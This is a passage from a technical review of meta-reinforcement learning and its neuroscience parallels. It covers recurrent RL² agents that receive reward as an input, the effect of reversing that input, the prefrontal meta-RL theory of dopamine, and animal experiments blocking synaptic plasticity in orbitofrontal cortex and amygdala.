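Knowing the last reward can also help an agent that has only one task and so doesn't need to work out which task it is in. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, trained a simulated walking robot that could sense its position and joint angles but not its speed. Adding the last reward to its inputs raised its return from 981.6 to 1,345.0, probably, according to Ni and colleagues, because the reward revealed how fast the robot was moving.

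### Does the hidden state hold a belief?

All this fits the idea that the network uses reward to update a belief about the task. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued on theoretical grounds that an agent that fully optimises an objective of this kind behaves as if it were doing Bayesian inference, with its memory holding the statistics needed for the inference.

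Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested what an RL² agent carries from one episode to the next. They trained a normal RL² agent and a second agent, RL¹, whose hidden state they reset after every episode. From the second episode on, they told RL¹ which task it was in. They reasoned that if the two agents behaved alike, RL² must be carrying information about which task it is in.

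The two agents did behave alike. In a bandit where one arm always gave a reward and the other never did, both averaged 9.5 rewards in 10 pulls. That is the most an agent can expect, because the first pull is a guess that reveals which arm to choose for the other nine. In a corridor with a goal at one end or the other, both agents searched in the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second, taking 15.5 steps on average.

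The result is less decisive than Alver and Precup suggest. Each environment had only two tasks, and a single pull or one trip down the corridor revealed which one the agent was in, so it never had to represent a probability of, say, 0.75 that it was in a given task. The experiment shows that identifying the task is enough to produce RL²'s behaviour, but it can't show that the network updates correctly on uncertain evidence.

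Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, had already studied uncertain evidence in ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. Their trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal Bayesian player. To compare the internal states of the two, they learned a translation from the network's hidden states to the ideal player's beliefs and another in reverse, then checked whether a translated state still led to the same outputs. The translation from network to ideal player worked well, but the reverse often did not, most likely because the network keeps details that the ideal player discards. For example, the ideal player holds the same belief after win, loss, win as after loss, win, win on the same arm, but a network may end up in two different states.

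*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent study. Its RL² agents earned nearly the best possible return on ordinary bandits, again without forming a compact internal belief. Their behaviour also suffered on two harder problems. In a version of the eleven-arm task without the separate input lines, they learned to pull the informative arm first but did not consistently use the information it gave. In the second problem, the agent must choose between two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger, and can first listen for the tiger at a small reward penalty. RL² fell short when the listening was unreliable and the tiger kept moving.

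Kuo and colleagues addressed this by splitting the agent into two networks. A recurrent network receives the observations, actions and rewards, and is trained only to predict the next observation and reward, not to earn reward. A separate policy network receives the recurrent network's summary and is trained to earn reward. This agent came close to the best possible return on both hard problems, and its summary was much closer to the ideal belief.

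The belief-state reading therefore describes the behaviour of these agents well, at least on small problems, but idealises their internal workings. It also explains some of their failures. Alver and Precup point out that RL² does badly when rewards are sparse, since the agent then has little evidence for updating its belief. They also cite a simulated ant-like robot that was trained only to walk forwards and could not adapt when it had to walk backwards. In their view, the agent's beliefs don't cover tasks that never came up in training, so reward cannot lead it to infer one.

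### How researchers use the design now

Ni and colleagues found that carefully tuned plain recurrent agents matched or beat specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments, only some of which were meta-RL tasks. For several years before that, researchers had regarded such agents as weak and preferred methods that estimate the task explicitly. Beck and colleagues objected that Ni and colleagues had used extra computing power to tune the recurrent agents and had compared them with only one specialised meta-RL method. In Beck and colleagues' broader comparison, with equal tuning, a recurrent agent also won, but only after they added a hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as the weights of another network.

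In Beck and colleagues' agent, the recurrent part takes in the rewards and produces a new set of policy weights at every step. This slightly complicates the frozen-weight test, because the policy's weights change at runtime even though the trained weights stay fixed. An experimenter who wants to rule out further training should freeze the trained weights and let the policy's weights vary.

Recent work has mostly kept the reward input and changed the agent's memory. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes recurrent policies as the default for agents that adapt without weight updates, and examines how their moment-to-moment activity produces a strategy that spans many steps. *METTA* (2026) separates adapting within an episode from gathering evidence about the task across episodes, so that the agent can use a longer history. Transformers, which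 process the history directly instead of compressing it into a hidden state, have also replaced recurrent networks in some of this work.

The main practical limit is the supply of training tasks. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, tested an updated version of RL² in a grid where every cell has its own reward and the agent has to find the best cell and stay there. The agent needed training on many different reward functions before it could handle new ones. As an alternative, they consider a behaviour foundation model, which learns to pursue a wide range of objectives without any rewards in training. At test time it fits a simple formula to the rewards it observes, and the fitted formula sets the policy's objective. The standard version fails when the environment itself varies. Their hybrid, MetaBFM, matches ordinary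 meta-RL on familiar kinds of task and can also handle reward functions from outside the training set.

### Feeding the network minus the reward

Suppose the outer loop trains an agent on the reward r as usual, but the network receives −r as input at each step. In the two-arm task, a win now arrives as −1 and a loss as 0. The agent should still learn to seek wins, because the outer loop still trains it to maximize r.

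Reversing the sign of the reward input would not change the agent's best behaviour. For any policy that works with the normal input, we can build a second policy that flips the sign of each input back and then acts as the original would. Given −r, it does exactly what the original does given r, so it earns the same reward. Since every policy has such a counterpart, the best achievable return is also the same. The agent only has to learn that an input of −1 multiplies the odds on an arm by three.

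The equivalence is even closer for an actual network. RL² receives the reward as a number and first multiplies it by some weights. If the sign of the reward input is reversed, reversing the signs of those weights cancels the change, since (−w) × (−r) = w × r. Initial weights are random and as likely to be negative as positive, so for every training run with the normal input there is an equally probable run with the reversed input in which the agent behaves identically throughout training.

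The reward input also doesn't need a minus sign to mark losses. Wins could arrive as 7 and losses as 3, or each payout could have its own input line, as in the eleven-arm task. Some codes may be easier to learn from than others, but the best policy is the same for any code that keeps different rewards distinct. A code that merges them loses information the agent needs. If the picture task supplied only the size of the payoff, 1 and −1 would both arrive as 1 and the agent could never tell which picture to choose. Removing the reward input, as Wang and colleagues did, is the extreme case of merging rewards.

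Reversing the reward in the weight update, by contrast, would produce an agent that looks for the worse arm. So the outer loop's reward determines what the agent aims for, and the reward input supplies evidence about how to get it. If the agent has nothing to find out, the reward input may have no effect. Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent trained only on bandits in which the first arm gives far more reward than the second. It will learn to pull the first arm regardless of the rewards it receives.

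The argument concerns agents trained with the reversed input. Reversing the input after training gives a very different result. Suppose a network learned the two-arm task with wins as 1 and losses as −1, and its weights were then frozen and its input reversed. It should now treat every loss as a win and settle on the worse arm, and its average reward should drop from nearly 0.75 a pull to nearly 0.25. This would count as a large effect on the frozen-weight test, but it would come from wrong information about wins and losses, with no drop in how strongly the agent seeks reward.

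### Dopamine depends on its wiring too

An obvious reply is that dopamine has no motivating effect of its own either, because what it does depends on the cells that receive it. If every cell that releases or responds to dopamine could be rebuilt so that less of it did what more of it does now, the rat would behave as it did before, and nobody would conclude that dopamine had never motivated it.

The reply is right. Any signal in any system could in principle carry the opposite sign, so the relabelling argument can't show whether a signal serves as evidence or as motivation. That depends on how the rest of the system uses the signal, and an RL² agent and a rat do seem to use it differently.

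In the bandit, the agent cannot change the rewards it has already collected, so they matter to its next choice only through what they imply about future rewards. The best policy must therefore treat two histories alike if they lead to the same belief and leave the same number of pulls. Suppose one agent has pulled left three times and won each time, and another has pulled right three times and lost each time. Both should give odds of 27 to 1, a probability of 0.96, that left is the good arm. The first has earned 3 and the second nothing, but an ideal agent would choose its next pull the same way in either position.

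Rats, unlike these networks, are wired to respond to something besides evidence. A burst of dopamine at the starting light got Berke's rats moving without affecting their later choices, and the salt-starved rats approached the salt lever with no new evidence about what it predicted. Outer-loop training on a bandit creates no pressure for a network to develop such responses.

A behaviour foundation model interprets reward with a formula its designers fixed, so it can't simply learn to read a reversed reward. Given −r, it would pursue the opposite objective. But it still uses the reward values as evidence of what the task is, so fixing the signal's meaning in advance would not be enough to close the gap.

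Effort is a harder case because a bandit agent has no way to try harder. But by Niv and colleagues' formula, time is worth more when rewards are plentiful. So if the tasks differed in how plentiful their rewards were, and acting quickly carried a penalty, the outer loop should produce an agent that speeds up after a run of rewards. The reward input would then change the agent's effort at once, with the weights fixed. If Niv and colleagues are also right that background dopamine tracks the reward rate, a recurrent agent could learn to do something quite close to this part of dopamine's job. What a given reward is worth to the agent would still not change, because the outer loop scores a reward of 1 the same way in every task.

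Mikulik and colleagues and Kuo and colleagues both found that trained networks also fall short of the ideal. Two histories with the same evidence can leave a network in different states, so an agent that has won three times on the left might act differently from one that has lost three times on the right. Testing this on a frozen network would take little work. If the winner were consistently more likely to choose left, the reward would be affecting its choices in some way beyond providing evidence, though the cause might well be imperfect learning rather than anything like motivation.

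## The prefrontal cortex modelled as a meta-reinforcement-learning system

Recurrent agents such as RL² learn a new task within a few steps because slow training has prepared them for it. In a 2018 paper in *Nature Neuroscience*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and six colleagues at DeepMind argued that the brain works in much the same way. In their theory, dopamine drives the slow training, or outer loop, while the fast learning, or inner loop, runs in the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that supports planning and short-term memory. They tested the idea in six simulations. In the last one, the network also receives a dopamine signal as an input while it acts.

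### Two systems for one job

The standard theory holds that dopamine carries a reward prediction error, which strengthens or weakens synapses in the striatum. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex also show cells that encode what the animal just chose, what reward followed and how much each option is now worth. Together, these signals resemble the steps of a learning algorithm. If so, the brain would have two complete systems for learning from reward, one that stores its results in synapses and another that holds them in ongoing activity.

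Some researchers had suggested that dopamine handles model-free learning, which repeats actions that were rewarded before, while the prefrontal cortex handles model-based learning, which uses knowledge of which events and actions lead to which outcomes. Later recordings made this division hard to maintain, because dopamine's prediction errors also reflected knowledge of a task's structure, which a record of past rewards alone could not have supplied.

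Wang and Kurth-Nelson propose instead that one system builds the other. They start from three premises that other researchers had already proposed. The first is that the prefrontal cortex and the parts of the striatum and thalamus that connect to it form a recurrent network. This network receives information about recent actions and rewards, and produces actions and estimates of value. The second is that dopamine adjusts the network's synapses by model-free reinforcement learning. The third is that animals face a stream of related tasks rather than a single one.

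If all three hold, the slow changes to the synapses should create a separate learning algorithm in the network's activity. The new algorithm need not resemble the one that produced it. For instance, a model-free outer loop could produce an inner loop that behaves in a model-based way.

### The simulated network

The simulations use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers. An ordinary recurrent network has to learn a precise calculation just to keep a number unchanged from one step to the next. An LSTM unit keeps its number by default:

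new value = f × old value + i × candidate

The unit computes the gates f and i, which lie between 0 and 1, and a candidate value from the current input and the network's previous output. Suppose a unit holds 0.8. With f = 1 and i = 0, it keeps that value at the next step. If a reward then arrives and the gates become f = 1 and i = 0.5, a candidate of 0.6 raises the value to 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1. With f = 0, the old value disappears. Another gate controls how much of the stored value reaches the rest of the network.

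Most of the simulations use 48 of these units, with the last action and last reward among their inputs, as in the 2016 agents. The training method is advantage actor-critic, which multiplies the policy gradient by the error

δ = R − V(current state)

where R adds up the discounted rewards over a stretch of steps, plus the critic's prediction for whatever follows. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the next three rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the critic predicts 0.5 for the time after that. Then R = 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 0.5 = 1.17. If the critic had predicted 1, δ is 0.17, and training makes the chosen action slightly more likely. The same error corrects the critic, and a small bonus for randomness keeps the policy from settling too soon.

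In the theory, δ stands for dopamine. The match is loose because the program computes each weight change by going back through 100 or more steps of the network's history, and the theory does not explain how dopamine could do that. Wang and Kurth-Nelson acknowledge that their model omits much of the anatomy and physiology. They aimed to reproduce the main patterns in each experiment and did not tune the model to fit the data closely.

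### Five experiments with reward as the input

The weights stayed fixed during every test.

One simulation follows experiments in which monkeys chose between two targets on a screen for juice. In the simulated version, a target becomes more likely to pay the longer the agent neglects it:

p = 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹

where p₀ is the target's basic probability and n is the number of trials since the agent last chose it. If the basic probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, four trials of neglect raise the poorer target to 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, which briefly makes it the better choice. A good strategy is to divide choices roughly in proportion to what each target has yielded. The monkeys did this, and so did the network, even with basic probabilities that the researchers had held back from training. Its units encoded the last action, the last reward, the combination of the two and the current value of the choice,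 as cells in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex did.

The next simulation examined the learning rate, which is the fraction of the gap between expectation and outcome that a learner closes each time. Someone who expects 0.5 and receives 1 moves to 0.55 with a rate of 0.1 and to 0.7 with a rate of 0.4. In an experiment by Behrens and colleagues, people chose between two options whose payoffs were steady in some periods and switched often in others. People used higher rates in the volatile periods, which makes sense because old results go out of date sooner. The network, which had been trained on both kinds of period, did the same. About 37 per cent of its units tracked the volatility, much as a region of the prefrontal cortex had in brain scans of the human players. When the researchers damped the two units that tracked it most strongly, the network learned more slowly, so these units helped to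 control the learning rate.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson point out that the network's learning rates were thousands of times larger than the outer loop's 0.00005. The comparison is a little unfair, because the network's rates scale changes to an expectation, while the outer loop's rate scales changes to weights. The frozen weights are better evidence that the network's learning was separate from the outer loop's, because the network's learning rate still rose and fell when the outer loop was no longer running.

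The simulation of inferred value addresses the evidence that had been hard to reconcile with the division of labour. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues had monkeys look at a target that appeared on the left or the right. Only one side gave juice at any time, and the sides occasionally swapped. Suppose the left target has been giving juice and suddenly gives none. A simple learner lowers its value for left but leaves its value for right at 0, because it has no new experience of right. The monkeys' dopamine cells, however, responded to the right target when it next appeared as though it now predicted juice.

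The network's prediction errors changed in the same way. Its value estimates come from the same units that track which side is being rewarded, so one unexpected lack of reward on the left also raises the prediction for the right. In the monkeys, though, dopamine responded less to an inferred change than to one they had experienced, and the model did not show this difference. In other monkeys, recordings from the lateral habenula, a small region that suppresses dopamine cells, fit the model better.

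In the fourth simulation, the network learned a version of the two-step task that Miller and colleagues had given to rats. Each first choice in this task leads to its usual room 80 per cent of the time. After the rarer route led to a reward, both the rats and the network tended to switch their first choice. A model-based learner's predictions accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the network's prediction errors, and adding a model-free learner's predictions accounted for almost no more. Brain scans of people had also shown model-based errors in the striatum, but people's behaviour on the task, unlike the network's, was not purely model-based. The task cannot show that the network plans ahead, because an agent that only tracked which room was better, with a fixed habit for each case, would make the same choices.

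The fifth simulation recreates an experiment Harlow published in 1949. He gave monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and replaced both objects after six trials. With enough practice, the monkeys needed only one trial with each new pair to learn which object hid the food. The network's version is an updated form of the picture task the 2016 agents learned. The network saw images of a computer screen and had to turn its view towards the picture it chose. Like the monkeys, it chose correctly from the second trial on, even with pictures it had never seen, and it did equally well when the wrong picture changed on every trial.

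This was the least reliable of the results. Only 14 of 50 networks reached top performance, and the published learning curves average those 14. Much of the difficulty was unrelated to reward, because the network first had to learn to keep its view on the screen. The successful networks took between 1,810 and 29,080 episodes to overcome such difficulties. The experiment shows only that this kind of training can produce Harlow's effect, not that it usually does.

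In an article for DeepMind's website, also titled *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) concluded from the results with frozen weights that dopamine-like reward also "conveys and encodes important information about abstract task and rule structure". The five simulations do not support a claim that strong. The network's input was the reward itself, and the signal that stood for dopamine acted only during training. By the time the weights were frozen, they already encoded the rules of each task, and the reward input only gave the network a number at each step to interpret using those rules.

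### Dopamine as the input

The theory requires that information about reward reach the prefrontal network, but it does not specify how. Wang and Kurth-Nelson suggest that dopamine might carry this information. The same signal would then slowly change synapses and immediately inform the network's activity. To test this, they replaced the reward input with the reward prediction error, and the network behaved much as before on the first five sets of tasks.

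This agrees with the argument that a trained network can use reward in any code that keeps the necessary information. But a prediction error is an awkward code because, once the critic's predictions are accurate, a lever that always gives reward and a lever that never does both produce an error of 0. A network that receives only the errors therefore has to retain information from earlier ones to identify the good lever, which an LSTM can do.

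Most actor-critic systems can discard the critic after training. In this variant, the critic must keep running for as long as the agent acts, with its own memory of what has happened, because the policy needs a prediction error at every step and computing one requires a current estimate of value.

The critic can't receive the prediction error as an input, because the error depends on the critic's output. For the sixth simulation, the researchers therefore split the network into two LSTMs of 48 units each, one for the critic and one for the actor. Both receive the observation and the last action, but the critic also receives the actual reward, while the actor receives the prediction error instead. Information about the reward therefore reaches the actor only through the error.

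### Blocking and triggering dopamine

The sixth simulation recreates an experiment by Stopper and colleagues (2014), in which rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and a lever that gave either a large reward or nothing. Bercovici, Princz-Lebel and colleagues (2018), in *Optogenetic Dissection of Temporal Dynamics of Amygdala-Striatal Interplay during Risk/Reward Decision Making*, used a similar task in the same laboratory. The safe lever gave one pellet, and the risky lever gave four pellets with a probability of 50 per cent in one half of the session and 12.5 per cent in the other. The risky lever therefore averaged 2 pellets a press at the better odds and 0.5 at the worse.

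Stopper and colleagues interfered with dopamine just as the rat found out what it had won. To suppress dopamine they stimulated the lateral habenula, and to trigger it they stimulated the area of the midbrain that contains the dopamine cells. In the simulation, Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained the network with normal errors, froze its weights and then added or subtracted a fixed amount from the error that reached the actor. The safe lever paid 1 and the risky lever 4, with the same two probabilities. The network's choices moved in the same direction as the rats' in all three cases:

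| When the intervention came | Rats | Network's error input | Choice of the risky lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a win on the risky lever | Dopamine suppressed | Lowered by 4 | Fell |
| After the safe lever's reward | Dopamine suppressed | Lowered by 1 | Rose |
| After a loss on the risky lever | Dopamine triggered | Raised by 1 | Rose |

The false error altered the network's activity, which led to different choices. The network's weights did not change, so its behaviour cannot have the standard explanation given for the rats, which is that the false error changed their synapses so that they valued the lever differently on later trials.

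Suppressing a win gives the actor the same signal as a loss. If the critic expects V, and leaving aside what it expects next, a win gives an error of 4 − V and a loss gives 0 − V. Subtracting 4 from the win's error also gives 0 − V.

An ideal player with this false information would also switch levers. Suppose good episodes, with a 0.5 chance of winning on the risky lever, and bad ones, with a 0.125 chance, are equally common. The player should choose the risky lever if the probability of a good episode is above one third. Each episode starts with five compulsory pulls of each lever, and suppose two of the five risky pulls win. Then

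P(good) = 0.5⁵ / (0.5⁵ + 0.125² × 0.875³) = 0.75

and the risky lever is worth 1.62 a pull on average, well above the safe lever's 1. If both wins look like losses, the player has apparently lost five times out of five. The same calculation gives

P(good) = 0.5⁵ / (0.5⁵ + 0.875⁵) = 0.06

and a value of only 0.59 a pull, so the player should choose the safe lever. It wants pellets as much as before but has the wrong idea of where to get them.

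The other two interventions fit this calculation less well. Lowering the error by 1 after a safe choice makes it look as if the safe lever gave nothing, and raising it by 1 after a risky loss makes it look as if the risky lever gave one pellet. Neither event happened in training, so the ideal player's rules do not cover them. The network's choices still shifted as the rats' did, perhaps because it had learned a rougher rule that treats a higher error after pressing a lever as a reason to prefer that lever.

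The experimenters' descriptions also suggest that the rats were keeping track of evidence. In the University of British Columbia's *Chemical signals in the brain help guide risky decisions*, Stan Floresco, one of the researchers, describes the brain as "keeping an internal score of wins and losses". Bercovici and colleagues write that bursts and dips of dopamine provide information about recent outcomes, which can influence later choices. Either description would fit a score stored in the rat's synapses as well as one held in its neural activity.

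The best argument that fast learning depends on neural activity rather than synaptic change is timing. When Wang and Kurth-Nelson wrote, they knew of no evidence that a rise in dopamine lasting less than a minute could noticeably change the strength of a synapse, and in many studies the change took minutes to build up. Yet an animal's choices often shift on the next trial, a few seconds later. The same doubt applies to the experiment in Berke's laboratory, where a burst of dopamine at the outcome made rats more likely to repeat their choice. If synapses change too slowly, part of this apparent teaching effect may have been a runtime effect. However, missing evidence is a weak basis for a theory, and faster synaptic changes may have gone undetected.

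The theory makes other testable predictions. If dopamine builds the prefrontal algorithm, disrupting dopamine signals while an animal first learns something like the two-step task should prevent model-based behaviour from developing. If the information about the task in the dopamine signal comes from the prefrontal network's value estimates, damaging that network should remove that information from the signal.

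### The taste of juice

Wang and Kurth-Nelson concede that a signal such as the taste of juice could carry reward information to the prefrontal network instead of dopamine. This possibility weakens the sixth simulation more than they acknowledge. A rat that wins four pellets also sees, smells and eats them. The simulated actor receives information about the pellets only through the prediction error, so a false error is bound to mislead it.

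If the actor received both the error and the taste, the two would always agree in training, and the network might come to rely on either one or on a mixture. If it relied on taste, changing the error with the weights frozen would not affect its choices. So the simulation shows that dopamine could inform the prefrontal network if the brain used it that way. The only evidence it gives that the brain does is its match with Stopper and colleagues' results in rats, which the older theory can also explain.

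Bercovici and colleagues found that dopamine is not the only signal about outcomes that affects choices on this kind of task. They silenced connections from the amygdala to the accumbens for seven seconds after each loss on the risky lever. At the worse odds, 10 of 15 rats then chose that lever more often than usual, as though their losses counted for less. Silencing the same connections after wins made no reliable difference. The effect of dopamine may also depend on the task. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) reports that, in a two-step task, stimulating or inhibiting dopamine cells at the outcome did not change mice's next choice.

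### Effort and bodily need

At best, the model gives dopamine a runtime role, which ordinary policy-gradient training does not. In that role, dopamine carries information about rewards the agent has already received. This account is hard to extend to dopamine's motivating effect, because the simulations leave out most of what that effect involves.

Like the bandit agents, the simulated agent has no way to try harder in response to a stronger signal. Wang and Kurth-Nelson also changed the error only after an outcome, whereas in Berke's rats, dopamine at the starting light, before any choice, got the animals moving. An experimenter could raise the network's error input at the start of a trial, but the network could not begin any faster.

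The model has no equivalent of hunger or fullness either. A win on the risky lever is worth 4 in every episode, however much the agent has already won. Bercovici and colleagues note that in earlier studies of similar tasks, feeding rats beforehand changed their choices even after many weeks of training. The model's anatomy is also too coarse to represent motivation separately. Wang and Kurth-Nelson include the ventral striatum, which contains the accumbens, in their prefrontal network, and they liken the ventral regions to a critic that estimates value. Dopamine release in the accumbens appears to affect whether an animal will work for a reward, but the accumbens has no such function in the model.

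A less prominent simulation in the same work comes closer to changing what the agent pursues. It tested whether the network could plan, which the two-step task had left open. The map had 32 places, with two possible moves from each, and stayed the same throughout training and testing. In every episode the researchers shuffled the payoffs among the places: one was worth 5, ten were worth 1 and the other 21 were worth −1. The network received the new payoffs as an input, had five steps to compute before it could move, and then made five moves. With its weights frozen, and on arrangements of payoffs it had not encountered before, it came close to the best possible score and beat an agent that always took the shortest path to the largest reward.

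In this task, an input changes what each place is worth to the agent, while its knowledge of the map stays in the weights. Robinson and Berridge made the same separation when they made their rats crave salt without teaching them anything new about the lever. But the network's input was a list of payoffs supplied by the researchers, which did not depend on a bodily state and had no connection to the signal that stood for dopamine. The dopamine signal changed the agent's information about payoffs in the lever task, while a different input changed the payoffs themselves in the map task, and the researchers did not build a network in which one signal did both.

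## Experiments on animals that test the prefrontal model

The 2018 theory of Wang and colleagues combines several claims, some of which could be true without the others. Animals may learn on two timescales, slowly through changes in synapses and quickly through changes in neural activity. Dopamine may drive the slow learning and may also carry information about each reward to the prefrontal network. Several laboratories have since tested parts of the theory in live animals by blocking changes in synapses, silencing neurons or altering dopamine at a chosen moment.

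### Blocking synaptic change in the orbitofrontal cortex

*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of the two timescales. The orbitofrontal cortex is the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. Mice chose between two spouts by licking left or right. On each trial, a computer loaded water into one spout with probability 0.6 and into the other with probability 0.1 (or 0.525 and 0.175), and the water stayed there until the mouse collected it. The probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials without any signal. Over weeks of daily sessions, the mice learned to favor whichever spout had given water more often in the last few trials.

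The group trained recurrent networks on the same task in sessions of 500 trials. The weights were updated only between sessions, so within a session the networks had to learn through their activity. Unlike the mice, the networks also learned that a spout becomes more likely to hold water the longer it goes unused.

To test whether mice learn in a similar way, the researchers stopped synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex from strengthening, using a protein that blue light switches on. The protein blocks CaMKII, an enzyme that neurons need to strengthen a synapse, but leaves existing connections as they are. Five mice had the protein and five littermates did not. All of them received the light for three seconds after every choice, through 30 sessions. The two groups performed alike for the first five sessions. After that, the mice with blocked plasticity fell behind and relied less on recent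 rewards. Hattori and colleagues describe these mice's learning as delayed, so plasticity in this area seems to make learning the task more efficient but not to be essential for it.

Another five mice learned the task normally, and the researchers blocked plasticity only once they were experts, in every second session. This made no detectable difference. But when the researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex in six expert mice between one trial and the next, on about 13 per cent of trials, recent rewards had little influence on the mice's choices on those trials. Each mouse fell back on a preference for one side, which drifted slowly over days, rather than choosing at random.

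So expert animals needed activity in the orbitofrontal cortex to use recent rewards, but did not need CaMKII-dependent plasticity there. The theory predicts this, but the experiment does not fully rule out the standard theory, because the light blocked plasticity in only one area. Synapses in the striatum, where the standard theory places this learning, could still have been changing from trial to trial while the orbitofrontal cortex supplied information the striatum needed. Hattori and colleagues also accept that forms of plasticity that do not depend on CaMKII may have continued.

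Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex affected only the next choice, and on later trials the mice largely went back to using their reward history. This is awkward for the strictest version of the theory, because if activity in that area had been the only record of past rewards, silencing it for more than two seconds should have erased the record. Either the silencing was incomplete or another part of the brain had kept a copy, in its own activity or in synapses. Hattori and colleagues expect that other areas help maintain these values.

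### Fast learning that fades overnight

A memory that exists only as neural activity should be fragile. Lee, Hennig and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, using mice that smelled one odour before water and another before nothing. Mice that expect water start licking before it arrives, so their licking shows what they have learned. The odours kept their meanings for some mice and swapped them halfway through every session for others.

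The mice that experienced repeated swaps came to learn them much faster. Lee and colleagues measured speed by a time constant, roughly the number of trials needed to complete 63 per cent of a change. The time constant for learning that an odour now meant water fell from 80.5 trials at first to 2.4 in the expert mice. For learning that it no longer meant water, the time constant fell from 52.3 trials to 8.1.

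The experts on the swapping task also forgot quickly. After a single day off, they licked for both odours, whereas mice whose odours had never swapped still responded correctly to the first odour they smelled after eight days off. Even a five-minute pause in the middle of a session reduced the experts' performance to chance.

The researchers then interfered with the basolateral amygdala, which helps to link cues with rewards. A drug that blocks CaMKII there impaired learning on the first day of the stable task but had no effect on animals that were already expert at the swapping task. Silencing the area's neurons while the odour was present harmed performance on both tasks. Silencing them in the gap between trials harmed only the swapping task, which suggests that the expert animals used activity in that gap to track which odour currently meant water.

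Lee and colleagues' simulations also answer an objection to the 2018 model, which is that Wang and colleagues' network could learn only through activity because its weights were frozen. Lee and colleagues let the weights change continuously, so the network could learn through weight changes or activity. When they then set the learning rate to zero, a network trained on stable odours could no longer learn a new value, but one with long experience of swaps still could. The second network had therefore moved to activity-based learning even though it could have kept learning through its weights.

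Such a network can also update a value without direct experience, as Bromberg-Martin and colleagues' monkeys did. After a swap, the researchers presented only one of the two odours for up to 20 trials. When the other odour appeared, expert mice had already changed their response to it, but novices had not. Other mice, trained in settings where the two odours always gained or lost value together, made the opposite inference.

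These findings support the idea of two timescales, but they come from the amygdala, which is outside the theory's prefrontal network. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* (2024) adds another region, so this kind of learning may not be confined to the prefrontal cortex.

Some results also fit poorly with the idea that learning simply shifts from synapses to prefrontal activity. On that view, experts should depend on prefrontal activity at least as much as beginners do. In Renström, Taylor and colleagues (2026), *Stage-Dependent Effects of “Too Little and Too Much” Medial Prefrontal Activity*, inhibiting the medial prefrontal cortex of rats impaired their early reversals, while reducing the area's normal inhibition impaired their late ones. The orbitofrontal cortex may work differently. In *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways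 in adaptive behavior* (2023), silencing it in monkeys impaired value learning both from direct experience and by inference.

### When a reward is a reason to leave

Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, recorded activity in the prefrontal cortex of four rats as they learned how to learn. The maze had three patches with two food ports each, and each port gave food with a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The rats first learned to find the best patch. The researchers then added a rule: if a rat went back and forth between the ports in one patch, the probability at each port fell by 80 per cent for the next visit. A port that started at 0.8 would drop to 0.16 and then to about 0.03. The probability recovered only when the rat went to another patch.

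On the first day, most rats stayed until the food ran out. By days five to seven they left sooner, often straight after a reward. In some sessions they visited a poorer patch only once and then returned to the best patch, even if the poorer one had given them food.

The researchers recorded from 70 to 500 neurons at a time in the medial prefrontal cortex and used this activity to estimate a "switch value", which is higher when another patch looks better than the present one. On the first day, a reward lowered the switch value, so the rat's present patch looked better. By the later days, the switch value rose even after a reward. In three of the four rats, a patch they had used up earlier also began to look good again as they re-entered it, before they could find out whether it had food. The activity of the whole population now moved differently from one state to the next, although individual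 neurons on average encoded value about as strongly as before.

This closely matches the trained agents on the two-step task, which could respond to a reward by abandoning the action that led to it. Food still gave the rats information about which patch was best, but it also meant that the port they had just used was nearly empty.

The evidence is correlational, because Sun and colleagues did not alter the activity they recorded. They also say they did not directly probe synaptic mechanisms, so the experiment cannot show that changes in synapses reshaped the activity. The switch values came from a model fitted to the rats' choices, so some of the change in the brain signal could reflect the change in behaviour. The researchers limited this problem by excluding the trials on which rats switched patches from the data used to build the decoder.

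Prefrontal activity recorded in monkeys looks even more like the running count that solves a two-armed bandit. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex and recurrent neural networks* (Kim, Chow and Averbeck, 2025) analysed 573 to 1,023 prefrontal neurons at once in two monkeys. One option gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and these probabilities swapped once in each block of 80 trials. Part of the population's activity tracked the probability that the swap had happened. It rose after an unrewarded choice, fell after a rewarded one and peaked around the trial on which the monkey switched its preference.

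Recurrent networks developed similar activity without ever learning from reward. The researchers had trained them to copy the choices of a Bayesian model. A resemblance between a brain and a network is therefore weak evidence about what trained the brain. This also applies to *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026), in which a meta-learning network reproduces activity patterns in the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques.

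### Changing dopamine at the outcome

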